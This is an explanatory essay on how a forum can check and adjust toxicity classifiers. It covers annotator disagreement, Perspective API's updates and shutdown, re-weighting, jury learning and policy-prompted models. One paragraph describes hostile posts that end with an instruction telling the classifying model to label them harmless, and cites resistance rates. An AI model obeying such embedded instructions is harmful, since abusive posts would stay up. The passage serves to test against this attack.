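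Non-binary participants agreed less than men and women with every system, which is the finding closest to the forum's concerns. Their correlation with Perspective was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for men. But men gave about six ratings per post and non-binary people only about one, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, roughly the level of agreement in the larger groups, having one rating instead of six would by itself lower a correlation of 0.34 to about 0.24. Every comparison used the same ratings, so finding the gap each time is less convincing than it seems. The study also didn't collect data on sexual orientation, so the forum can't use it to see how lesbians or gay men compare.

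Correlations also don't show whether a site's threshold still works. If a classifier halved all its scores, its correlation with each group's judgments would stay the same, but a site that hides posts scoring 0.8 or more would no longer hide any. The forum should instead count errors at the threshold it uses. For each group, it should count the posts the classifier flags that the group would keep, and the posts it misses that the group would hide.

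Demographic groups may also be the wrong way to divide people. Cambo and Gergle studied 1.6 million ratings of Wikipedia discussion comments by 3,591 annotators. Most pairs of annotators had rated few of the same comments, so the researchers described each annotator by the topics of the comments they had given each rating. They then used an algorithm to group similar annotators and found clusters of 1,730 and 900 people. The clusters seemed to differ over how much anger is acceptable in an argument about an article. The larger one rated an editor's tirade about racism and acupuncture "very toxic", while the smaller one considered it a healthy contribution.

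These clusters were far more distinct than demographic groups, scoring 0.37 on a measure of separation, compared with less than 0.02 for the demographic groups. The comparison favours the clusters, because the algorithm was designed to find well-separated groups and could leave out the quarter or so of annotators who fitted neither. Still, the forum's members might divide more by their tolerance for anger than by age or gender, and the owners would miss this if they compared only demographic groups.

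Cambo and Gergle placed several models on the same map as the annotators. The models that best predicted the most common label fell in an area with few annotators. Combining labels could therefore produce a view that hardly anyone holds, though the researchers warn against reading too much into a two-dimensional map. Cambo also labelled 97 comments himself to find his own position on the map, and he was closer to the smaller cluster than he had expected. The forum's owners could do the same before interpreting anyone else's labels.

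Sites that moderate with language models need these comparisons too. On the 2022 posts in *Hatevolution*, the F1 for hateful posts was 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Perspective and 0.06 for OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service for flagging harmful text. The Moderation API's low score may partly reflect a different definition or a high threshold, but the service still missed nearly all the posts that annotators considered hateful. Di Bonaventura and colleagues scored every system against one label per post, so their results show that the systems differ, but not whose judgments each one matches. Chance and Chang's 2026 tests of eight systems on slurs come closer to showing this, because they used labels from the communities concerned. Newer models may differ less, but a site can't assume that they do.

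### A probe the forum can repeat

The forum can check its classifier with far fewer people than Santy and colleagues used. Its owners could set aside 150 old posts, including self-descriptions, quoted abuse and attacks without slurs, and never use them for training. Every six months, 15 people drawn at random from the represented group would say whether the forum should hide each post. At 15 seconds a post, this would take each person about 40 minutes. Each round would produce 2,250 labels, about 1% as many as the news site collected.

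Fifteen people can't settle what members think of one borderline post, but totals across many posts are much more reliable. Suppose a majority would keep 100 of the posts. The owners might decide to stop using the classifier if it flags ten or more of those 100, until they find out why. The classifier would reach that limit by chance about 3% of the time if its true error rate on such posts were 5%, and about 94% of the time if the rate were 15%. The owners also need a limit for missed attacks, and how strict each limit should be depends on how they weigh the two harms.

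The owners should publish both limits before the first round. Otherwise, people who have worked on a classifier for months will probably find a reason to excuse any result.

A bad result doesn't tell the owners what has changed. To learn that, they need to invite some of the previous participants back, add a few recent posts each time, and keep the classifier's scores from every round. They can then make these comparisons:

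| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The same members' answers to the same posts, now and a year ago | Members have changed their views |
| Newer and long-standing members' answers to the same posts | A change in membership could change the majority |
| The classifier's errors on old and recent posts, judged by the same members | The language or the subjects have changed |
| The classifier's scores for the same posts, now and a year ago | Somebody has updated the classifier |

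The probe reaches only people the owners think to invite, so it would probably miss the refugees who use translation software. The owners could end each round by asking who else these posts might affect. They could also tell people when the forum hides a post and give them an easy way to object. If several people mention translation in their objections, the owners will have found a group they never recorded.

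### What happened with Perspective API

Perspective's users had little chance of noticing most of these changes. From 2017, newspapers, platforms and researchers sent it text, and it gave the same words the same score regardless of who wrote them or where they appeared. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it or compared it with other systems in 83 of these papers, and used it to measure toxicity in online discussions in 50. They used it to evaluate language models in 61, and to remove text from language models' training data in 29. The remaining 18 were general critiques.

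The classifier often fitted these new settings badly. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility, and no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. In another, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

Outsiders could measure such gaps, but they could not tell whether Perspective treated a dialect unfairly because of the service's annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw. Cambo and Gergle report that Jigsaw used the Wikipedia dataset to build models for Perspective, and that dataset includes annotators' age, gender, education and first language. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless describe Perspective's annotators as undocumented. Both can be right, because Jigsaw eventually trained the service on 38 million records in 18 languages,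 and readers can learn little about who labelled the rest from a description of the 3,591 people who rated Wikipedia comments.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it could not cover them all there. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, since people keep inventing slurs and coded language. But a site that kept its threshold at 0.8 could start hiding different comments after an update without knowing why.

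Researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text used to test whether language models produce toxic replies. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used comparison of their toxicity. The text was the same both times, so changes in how people write can't explain the difference. The researchers could find it only because they had a fixed set of texts and the old scores, as in the last row of the forum's table.

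Some uses of Perspective also hid its mistakes. Developers used it to filter training data for language models, and researchers then used it to grade those models. If it wrongly flagged a reclaimed slur, the filter could remove text that might have helped a model learn the word's friendly use. A model that avoided the word would then get a good score from the same classifier. Only labels from people who use the word that way could have exposed the error.

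Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its notice to users. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so some of the judgements Perspective learned will outlast it, and switching to Detoxify may not change much about whose views a site follows.

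Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets, which will let researchers compare later classifiers with Perspective. The archive doesn't cover a newspaper's own comment section, so a newspaper that still relies on Perspective should run a few hundred of its comments through the service and save the scores, the date, and its threshold. After December 31, it will have no other way to find out which of its readers' comments a replacement treats differently than Perspective did.

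## Changing whose judgement a classifier follows

Suppose the classifier fails the forum's January probe by flagging 14 of the 100 posts that most members would keep. The owners had promised to stop using it if it flagged ten or more. They can't afford 200,000 new labels, but they may not need them. They could change how much each group's old labels count, predict how the original annotators would judge new posts, have a language model apply a written policy, or ask members to relabel only some of the posts. Which of these they can do depends largely on what the news site kept when it built the dataset.

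### Changing how much each group counts

Re-weighting gives groups of annotators more or less influence than their share of the dataset. It is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new labels. A comment's score is:

*score* = Σ *w*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of group *i*, *t*ᵢ is the share of that group who call the comment toxic, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that 30% of LGBTQ+ annotators and 60% of the others call a forum member's joke toxic, and that the forum flags anything scoring 0.5 or higher. LGBTQ+ people make up about 10% of the annotators, so weighting each group by its share of the dataset gives a score of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the forum flags the joke. If LGBTQ+ people make up 70% of the group the forum wants to represent, weighting by those shares gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39, and the joke stays up.

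The decision flips once LGBTQ+ annotators have more than a third of the weight. So for this joke, the owners only need to be confident that well over a third of members are LGBTQ+, which they could learn from an anonymous poll. They don't need an exact count of members' sexual orientations.

The price of re-weighting is that a few people end up with most of the influence. Suppose the site has 1,000 annotators, 100 of them LGBTQ+. To get from 10/90 to 70/30, each LGBTQ+ annotator's label has to count 7 times (0.7 / 0.1) and everyone else's a third of a time (0.3 / 0.9). Survey statisticians estimate how much information is left with the effective sample size, where *v*ⱼ is the weight of annotator *j*:

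*n*ₑ = (Σ *v*ⱼ)² / Σ *v*ⱼ²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,000 = 200. Even if all 1,000 people had labelled the joke, weighting would increase the margin of error on its score from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

The problem is much worse in practice because only five people labelled each comment. If one of the five is LGBTQ+, that person has 84% of the weight, and their misclick could decide the comment's label. If none of the five is, which happens for about 59% of comments, re-weighting cannot add an LGBTQ+ person's judgement to that comment. The training algorithm can still learn from similar comments that LGBTQ+ annotators did label, so the site should apply the weights during training instead of correcting each comment separately.

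The owners could also cap the weights at 3. The two groups would then have equal influence, the effective sample would rise to 360, and the joke would score 0.45. The result would be less representative of the forum but more stable.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested re-weighting in a simulation. They used 12 real labels for each of 3,000 tweets to simulate two equally common types of annotator, one less likely and one more likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive. They deleted half the labels from the stricter type, then restored the balance by duplicating that type's remaining labels.

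Models trained on the unbalanced labels gave scores further from the population's opinion, and the gap grew as the two types differed more. Duplicating labels brought the scores for offensive language close to what a balanced pool would have produced. It did not clearly improve the scores for hate speech, which was rarer, except on tweets where opinion was nearly evenly divided.

The imbalance made little difference to how accurately the models classified tweets as offensive or inoffensive, perhaps because it was fairly mild. Even the most extreme setting lowered a tweet's expected score by at most 0.15, less than the 0.18 difference between the forum and the news site on the joke. The imbalance was also easy to correct, because each label from the stricter type had to count only twice as much as one from the other type, whereas an LGBTQ+ annotator's label has to count 21 times as much as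 anyone else's to suit the forum.

The simulated annotators differed only by type, so weighting by type was certain to help. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the recorded traits are related to the labels. The LGBTQ+ people who labelled comments for the news site are also crowdworkers, who may judge jokes differently from forum members. The general public may also differ from the forum's other members, many of whom might be friends or parents of LGBTQ+ people.

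Re-weighting old labels can't account for changes in people's opinions. Suppose the share of LGBTQ+ people who call the joke toxic has risen from 30% to 55% since the site collected its labels. The correct score for the forum is now 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.565, so the classifier should flag the joke. The old labels still give 0.39, even with the correct weights.

A group's judgements can't be weighted if nobody recorded which annotators belong to it. The owners want to represent long-standing members, and the annotators' sexual orientation is only a rough substitute for length of membership.

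### Predicting how each annotator would vote

Jury learning deals with the comments that nobody from a group has labelled. Gordon and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a way to choose a classifier's judges after collecting the labels. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers that captures its wording.
2. The system looks up a similar list for an annotator, learned from that person's past labels, and one for each group the annotator belongs to, learned from everyone in the group.
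3. A neural network combines these lists and predicts the rating the annotator would give the comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
4. The owners specify a jury, such as eight LGBTQ+ people and four others. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who match and averages their predicted ratings.
5. The software repeats the draw, 100 times in the researchers' tests, and the median of the averages is the verdict.

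The network is adapted from recommender systems, which predict a viewer's rating of a film from how that viewer and similar people rated other films. A new comment, unlike most films, has no ratings yet, so the prediction relies heavily on the comment's wording. The group lists help when an annotator has labelled very few comments, and the individual list records how that annotator differs from the group.

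Taking the median protects the verdict from bad predictions about a few jurors, but much less from predictions that are wrong in the same way for a whole group. The software also reports how many of the sampled juries agreed, so the owners could send close cases to a moderator.

A jury re-weights predicted labels instead of collected ones. Giving LGBTQ+ annotators eight of the twelve seats gives them two-thirds of the weight. Using predicted labels provides a label from every annotator for every comment and lets the owners change the jury without retraining the model. However, some of those labels are wrong in ways that nobody can see.

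The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment. Gordon and colleagues call this a conditional jury and suggest, for example, reserving six seats for women when a tweet contains "#metoo". The forum could reserve seats for lesbians when a post contains "dyke". But a keyword rule would miss an attack on lesbians that uses no slur, so the owners would need a better way to identify a post's subject.

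A counterfactual jury is the jury that reverses the verdict with the fewest changed seats. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.6 from LGBTQ+ jurors and 1.4 from others, and the forum flags comments that average more than 1. Eight LGBTQ+ jurors and four others average 0.87, so the joke stays up. An even split averages exactly 1, which is still not above the threshold. If the owners give three LGBTQ+ seats to other people, the average rises to 1.07 and the verdict flips. A member who wanted the joke removed could see that the result didn't depend on one borderline seat.

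### How well the juries worked

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, then tested it on 5,000 new comments. Its predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

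A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual histories had an average error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and modelling each person accounted for the rest. This counts against representing a community by its demographics alone.

The researchers then asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit or Twitch to design juries for an invented social media platform. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and left out two whose designers had misunderstood the "Other" option.

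Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's mix of annotators, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Eight moderators expected their juries to capture minority views better, and six expected more comments to count as toxic.

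On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was at least slightly toxic. Among the comments whose decisions changed, 46.4% of pairs of annotators had disagreed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

We can't attribute the whole 13.6% to the moderators' choices. The jury model and the standard classifier work differently, so they would have disagreed about some comments even if every moderator had chosen the same mix of annotators as the dataset. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also running the jury model with that mix, but they don't report doing so. They also didn't ask a real community whether the new decisions were better.

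The results are from 2022, and today's language models are much better at interpreting comments, but the method's other limits remain. It needs annotator-level labels, and it can include only groups that the builder recorded and that supplied enough annotators. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' jury seats because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits. A simulated jury also can't deliberate, and it will keep voting as its members did when they labelled the data.

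Privacy is a problem too. Somebody who agreed to label a few comments may not expect software to predict her opinion of every later comment. On an LGBTQ+ forum, a leak could reveal her sexual orientation and how she would probably have voted on a friend's post. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about such risks when collecting new data, but that comes too late for people whose labels are already in a dataset.

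### Whom annotator models predict well

Researchers have since built many other annotator models, which predict how a particular person would label something new. Xu and Jurgens place jury learning among the models that store a compact description of each annotator, which makes it practical to model thousands of people. The alternative is to give each annotator a separate output, as in the HateXplain model with 106 outputs, but this becomes unwieldy with many annotators. One newer design models combinations of demographic traits, and another generates a small adjustment to a language model for each annotator.

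Annotators' demographics are much less useful than they seem. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. They gave the model the text alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, the text with a code identifying the annotator, or all of these together.

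When the model predicted how annotators it had seen in training would label new texts, demographics improved its predictions somewhat, and the code identifying each annotator improved them far more. Adding demographics to the code made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had not seen, demographics brought almost no benefit over the text alone.

This is because the model had mostly used demographics to identify individual annotators. The improvement was greatest for annotators with a unique combination of traits, and there was no consistent improvement for those with common combinations. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those traits are enough to identify her.

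The same thing could explain some of the benefit Gordon and colleagues got from groups, since they used at least seven traits and tested their model on new comments but not on new people. However, Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions and identifying codes made them worse, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Orlikowski and colleagues used only American annotators and did not test sexual orientation, which might matter more for slurs aimed at LGBTQ+ people than education does for politeness.

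An annotator model trained on the news site's data might predict the site's 92 LGBTQ+ annotators quite well but still predict the forum's own members poorly. Telling a language model to answer "as a lesbian" is even less likely to work, since the researchers found that the untrained model predicted individuals poorly when the prompt only described the annotator. The forum's owners would do better to have members label some posts and train the model on their answers.

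Even people in the training data don't all benefit equally. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and compared the errors for different annotators. The algorithms did worse on annotators who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the square of the scale's range.

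On a scale from 0 to 4, the squared error is 0.4 higher for an annotator who is one standard deviation more contrary than average. If predictions are typically off by 1 point for an average annotator, they would be off by about 1.2 points for this one. The difference is modest, but it affects the people whom majority voting already overrules.

The study can't distinguish annotators who disagree on principle from those who are careless. A lesbian who consistently approves of reclaimed slurs and a man who clicks at random will both disagree with other annotators, but only her answers can be predicted. Some of the extra error must come from careless annotators. The researchers also didn't test jury learning itself, and they deliberately left out algorithms that use demographics.

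Lowmanstone and colleagues expected the algorithms to do worse on people who had labelled less, but found no significant effect. This does not show that a few labels from each member are enough, because they compared different people instead of removing labels from the same person, and people who label a lot may be harder or easier to predict for other reasons.

The forum's owners should therefore report an annotator model's errors separately for members who often dissent, a check that most builders skip. A good average could hide bad predictions for the very people the owners wanted to hear. Xu and Jurgens note that researchers in this area mostly describe differences between groups without saying which are acceptable, so the owners would have to set that limit themselves.

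### Putting the choice in a written policy

A policy-prompted classifier is a language model that reads a written policy along with each post and decides whether the post breaks it. The forum can use one even if the news site kept nothing. The owners can change the standard by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models of this kind that anyone can download, modify and run. Both write out their reasoning. The announcement contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and learn it only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI recommends using the new models when harms are changing quickly, when the subject is nuanced, or when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier. All three conditions probably apply to the forum.

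The forum's policy might read:

> Hide a post that threatens, insults or demeans a person or group, whether or not it contains a slur. Do not hide a post because its author uses a slur about herself or quotes abuse she has received. If one member uses a slur about another, hide the post only if the exchange is hostile. If you can't tell whom a slur is aimed at, send the post to a moderator.

Members can read this policy and argue with it, which they can't do with a set of weights. Its wording, rather than the labels, now determines whose judgement the classifier follows, and the owners can settle that choice by asking members about the wording. They can also adopt someone else's policy, but then they adopt its author's values too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. An LGBTQ+ forum with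 teenage members would want to check how such a policy treats frank discussion of sexuality before using it.

But no policy can spell out everything, so the model still has to decide what counts as "demeaning" or "hostile". It learned how to interpret those words in training. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, training the model by rewarding it for matching correct judgements from human experts. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying technical report describes those experts. So even if the forum writes its whole policy itself, it still depends on annotators it knows nothing about.

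Some evidence suggests that language models' own judgements fit some people better than others. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four general-purpose models label posts from four content moderation datasets. When a model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. All four models' judgements were also consistently further from those of some demographic groups than others. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test how they applied a community's own policy, so a newer model following a detailed policy could behave differently.

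ShieldGemma provides a more direct warning. When Chance and Chang added a sentence allowing reclaimed slurs to its policy, the model became more lenient towards derogatory uses as well. The owners can test for this by changing one sentence at a time. Suppose they collect 50 posts that quote abuse and 50 real attacks, and then add the sentence about quotations:

| Posts hidden | Before the change | After, if the model applies the distinction | After, if it only becomes more lenient |
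|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that quote abuse | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 real attacks | 45 | 44 | 30 |

The owners should write the policy using half of their test posts and set the other half aside until they have settled the wording. If they keep editing the policy until the model classifies every test post correctly, they will learn only that the policy works on those posts.

OpenAI's own accuracy figures are hard to apply to a forum. The technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025), gives the larger one an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test, slightly ahead of the 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. The model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label for all of them. If there were ten policies and mistakes on each were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about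 93% accuracy per policy. OpenAI also decided which labels were correct, so the test doesn't measure how often LGBTQ+ forum members would agree with the model.

The model's written reasoning can mislead people too. OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. The forum should check the reasoning before pasting it into a removal notice. It is more useful for finding ambiguous words in the policy, since the owners can look for posts where the model's explanation relies on a meaning they didn't intend.

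Hostile visitors might also address the model by ending a post with an instruction to classify it as harmless. OpenAI tested how well the models resisted similar tricks in ordinary chat. The larger one resisted 73% of attempts to make it say a forbidden phrase, compared with 78% for the model it was based on. The smaller one resisted 51%, compared with 64%. These rates could be quite different when the model is classifying posts, but the owners should include a few such posts in their tests.

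The method costs more to run than to set up, because writing a policy may take an afternoon but the model then has to reason about every post. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content needs the slower model, and even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. The news site might not be able to afford that much computing, though the forum, with 400 posts a day, probably could. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so human labels remain useful.

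Smaller models are lowering running costs. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announces a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and scores a post on several categories at once, fast enough for live chat. The announcement comes jointly from the model's maker and ROOST, a non-profit that provides safety tools, so the forum should run its own tests before relying on the model.

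Another advantage of a downloadable model is that the forum's owners can keep the same copy for as long as they like, whereas Perspective's users could not prevent updates that changed its scores. If the model's decisions on the same posts change, the owners will know that somebody edited the policy or the settings.

### Asking people again

Partial relabelling means collecting new labels only for the posts where the old ones are most likely to be wrong. It can account for people changing their minds, which re-weighting and annotator models can't, and it costs far less than starting again.

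Suppose 2% of the news site's 40,000 comments contain a slur. If five forum members label each of those 800 comments, they will produce 4,000 labels. At 15 seconds per label, that is about 17 hours of work, or 20 minutes from each of 50 members. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $250, compared with $12,500 for relabelling all 40,000 comments.

The members' labels should replace the old ones rather than be added to them. If 90% of the original annotators called a comment toxic and 20% of members do, combining five labels from each group would give an average of 0.55, so the forum would still hide a comment that most of its members want to keep.

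The hard part is choosing which comments to relabel. The moderators' juries changed decisions mostly on divisive comments, but relabelling only comments on which the original annotators disagreed would miss most of those on which members disagree with the public. The public largely agrees about those comments, so the annotators often will too. For example, if 90% of the public would call a reclaimed slur toxic, all five annotators will do so 59% of the time.

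The owners could find those comments with a list of slurs, but they should also have members label a random sample of perhaps 500. If the old labels are often wrong on a kind of comment that nobody thought of, the sample will probably include some examples.

Relabelling old comments also can't teach a classifier about language that isn't in them. The news site's readers may rarely describe themselves with slurs or quote abuse from their parents. The forum should include its own recent posts, except those it uses for the probe. The owners should also record which labels came from members and which from the public.

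Sometimes so much has changed that the owners should collect a new dataset. The forum would have good reason to do so if its members, their language and the purpose of the classifier all differed from the news site's, because fixing the old labels could take nearly as much work as replacing them.

A new dataset can be smaller than the old one. The owners could start by adapting an existing language model with the 400 posts they had planned to have members label, then add more only if the next test shows that the classifier needs them. They should also have members label a few hundred of the old comments. Otherwise, if the new classifier behaves differently, they won't know how much of the difference comes from the new labellers and how much from the new posts.

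### Matching the remedy to the change

The right remedy depends on what has changed. If newcomers joined in July and the forum already has labels from both newcomers and long-standing members, re-weighting may be enough. If long-standing members have changed their minds, the forum needs new labels from them. The owners can use their probe results to find the right row in this table, and should test any remedy on posts that members have labelled recently before letting the changed classifier hide anything.

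| What has changed | Cheapest remedy likely to work | What it needs | Signs that it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of groups, but not their views | Re-weighting | Annotator-level labels, each annotator's group and the groups' current shares | A few people carry most of the weight, or current members disagree with their group's old labels |
| The community, but some of the original annotators judge posts much as its members do | Annotator model | Annotator-level labels with a code for each person, and a test set labelled by members | Predictions match members no better than the old classifier did, or are much worse for dissenters |
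| The written rule | New policy text | A clear rule, a model that can apply it and test posts labelled under it | Changing one sentence alters decisions on unrelated posts |
| Members' views on particular kinds of post | Partial relabelling | Current members and enough posts of those kinds | Errors remain common in a random sample |
| The people affected, who now include a group nobody recorded | Partial relabelling | People from that group and posts that affect them | Too few people or posts to measure the errors |
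| The community, its language and the classifier's purpose | Full recollection | Money or many volunteers, and a new statement of whom the classifier represents | The next probe fails |
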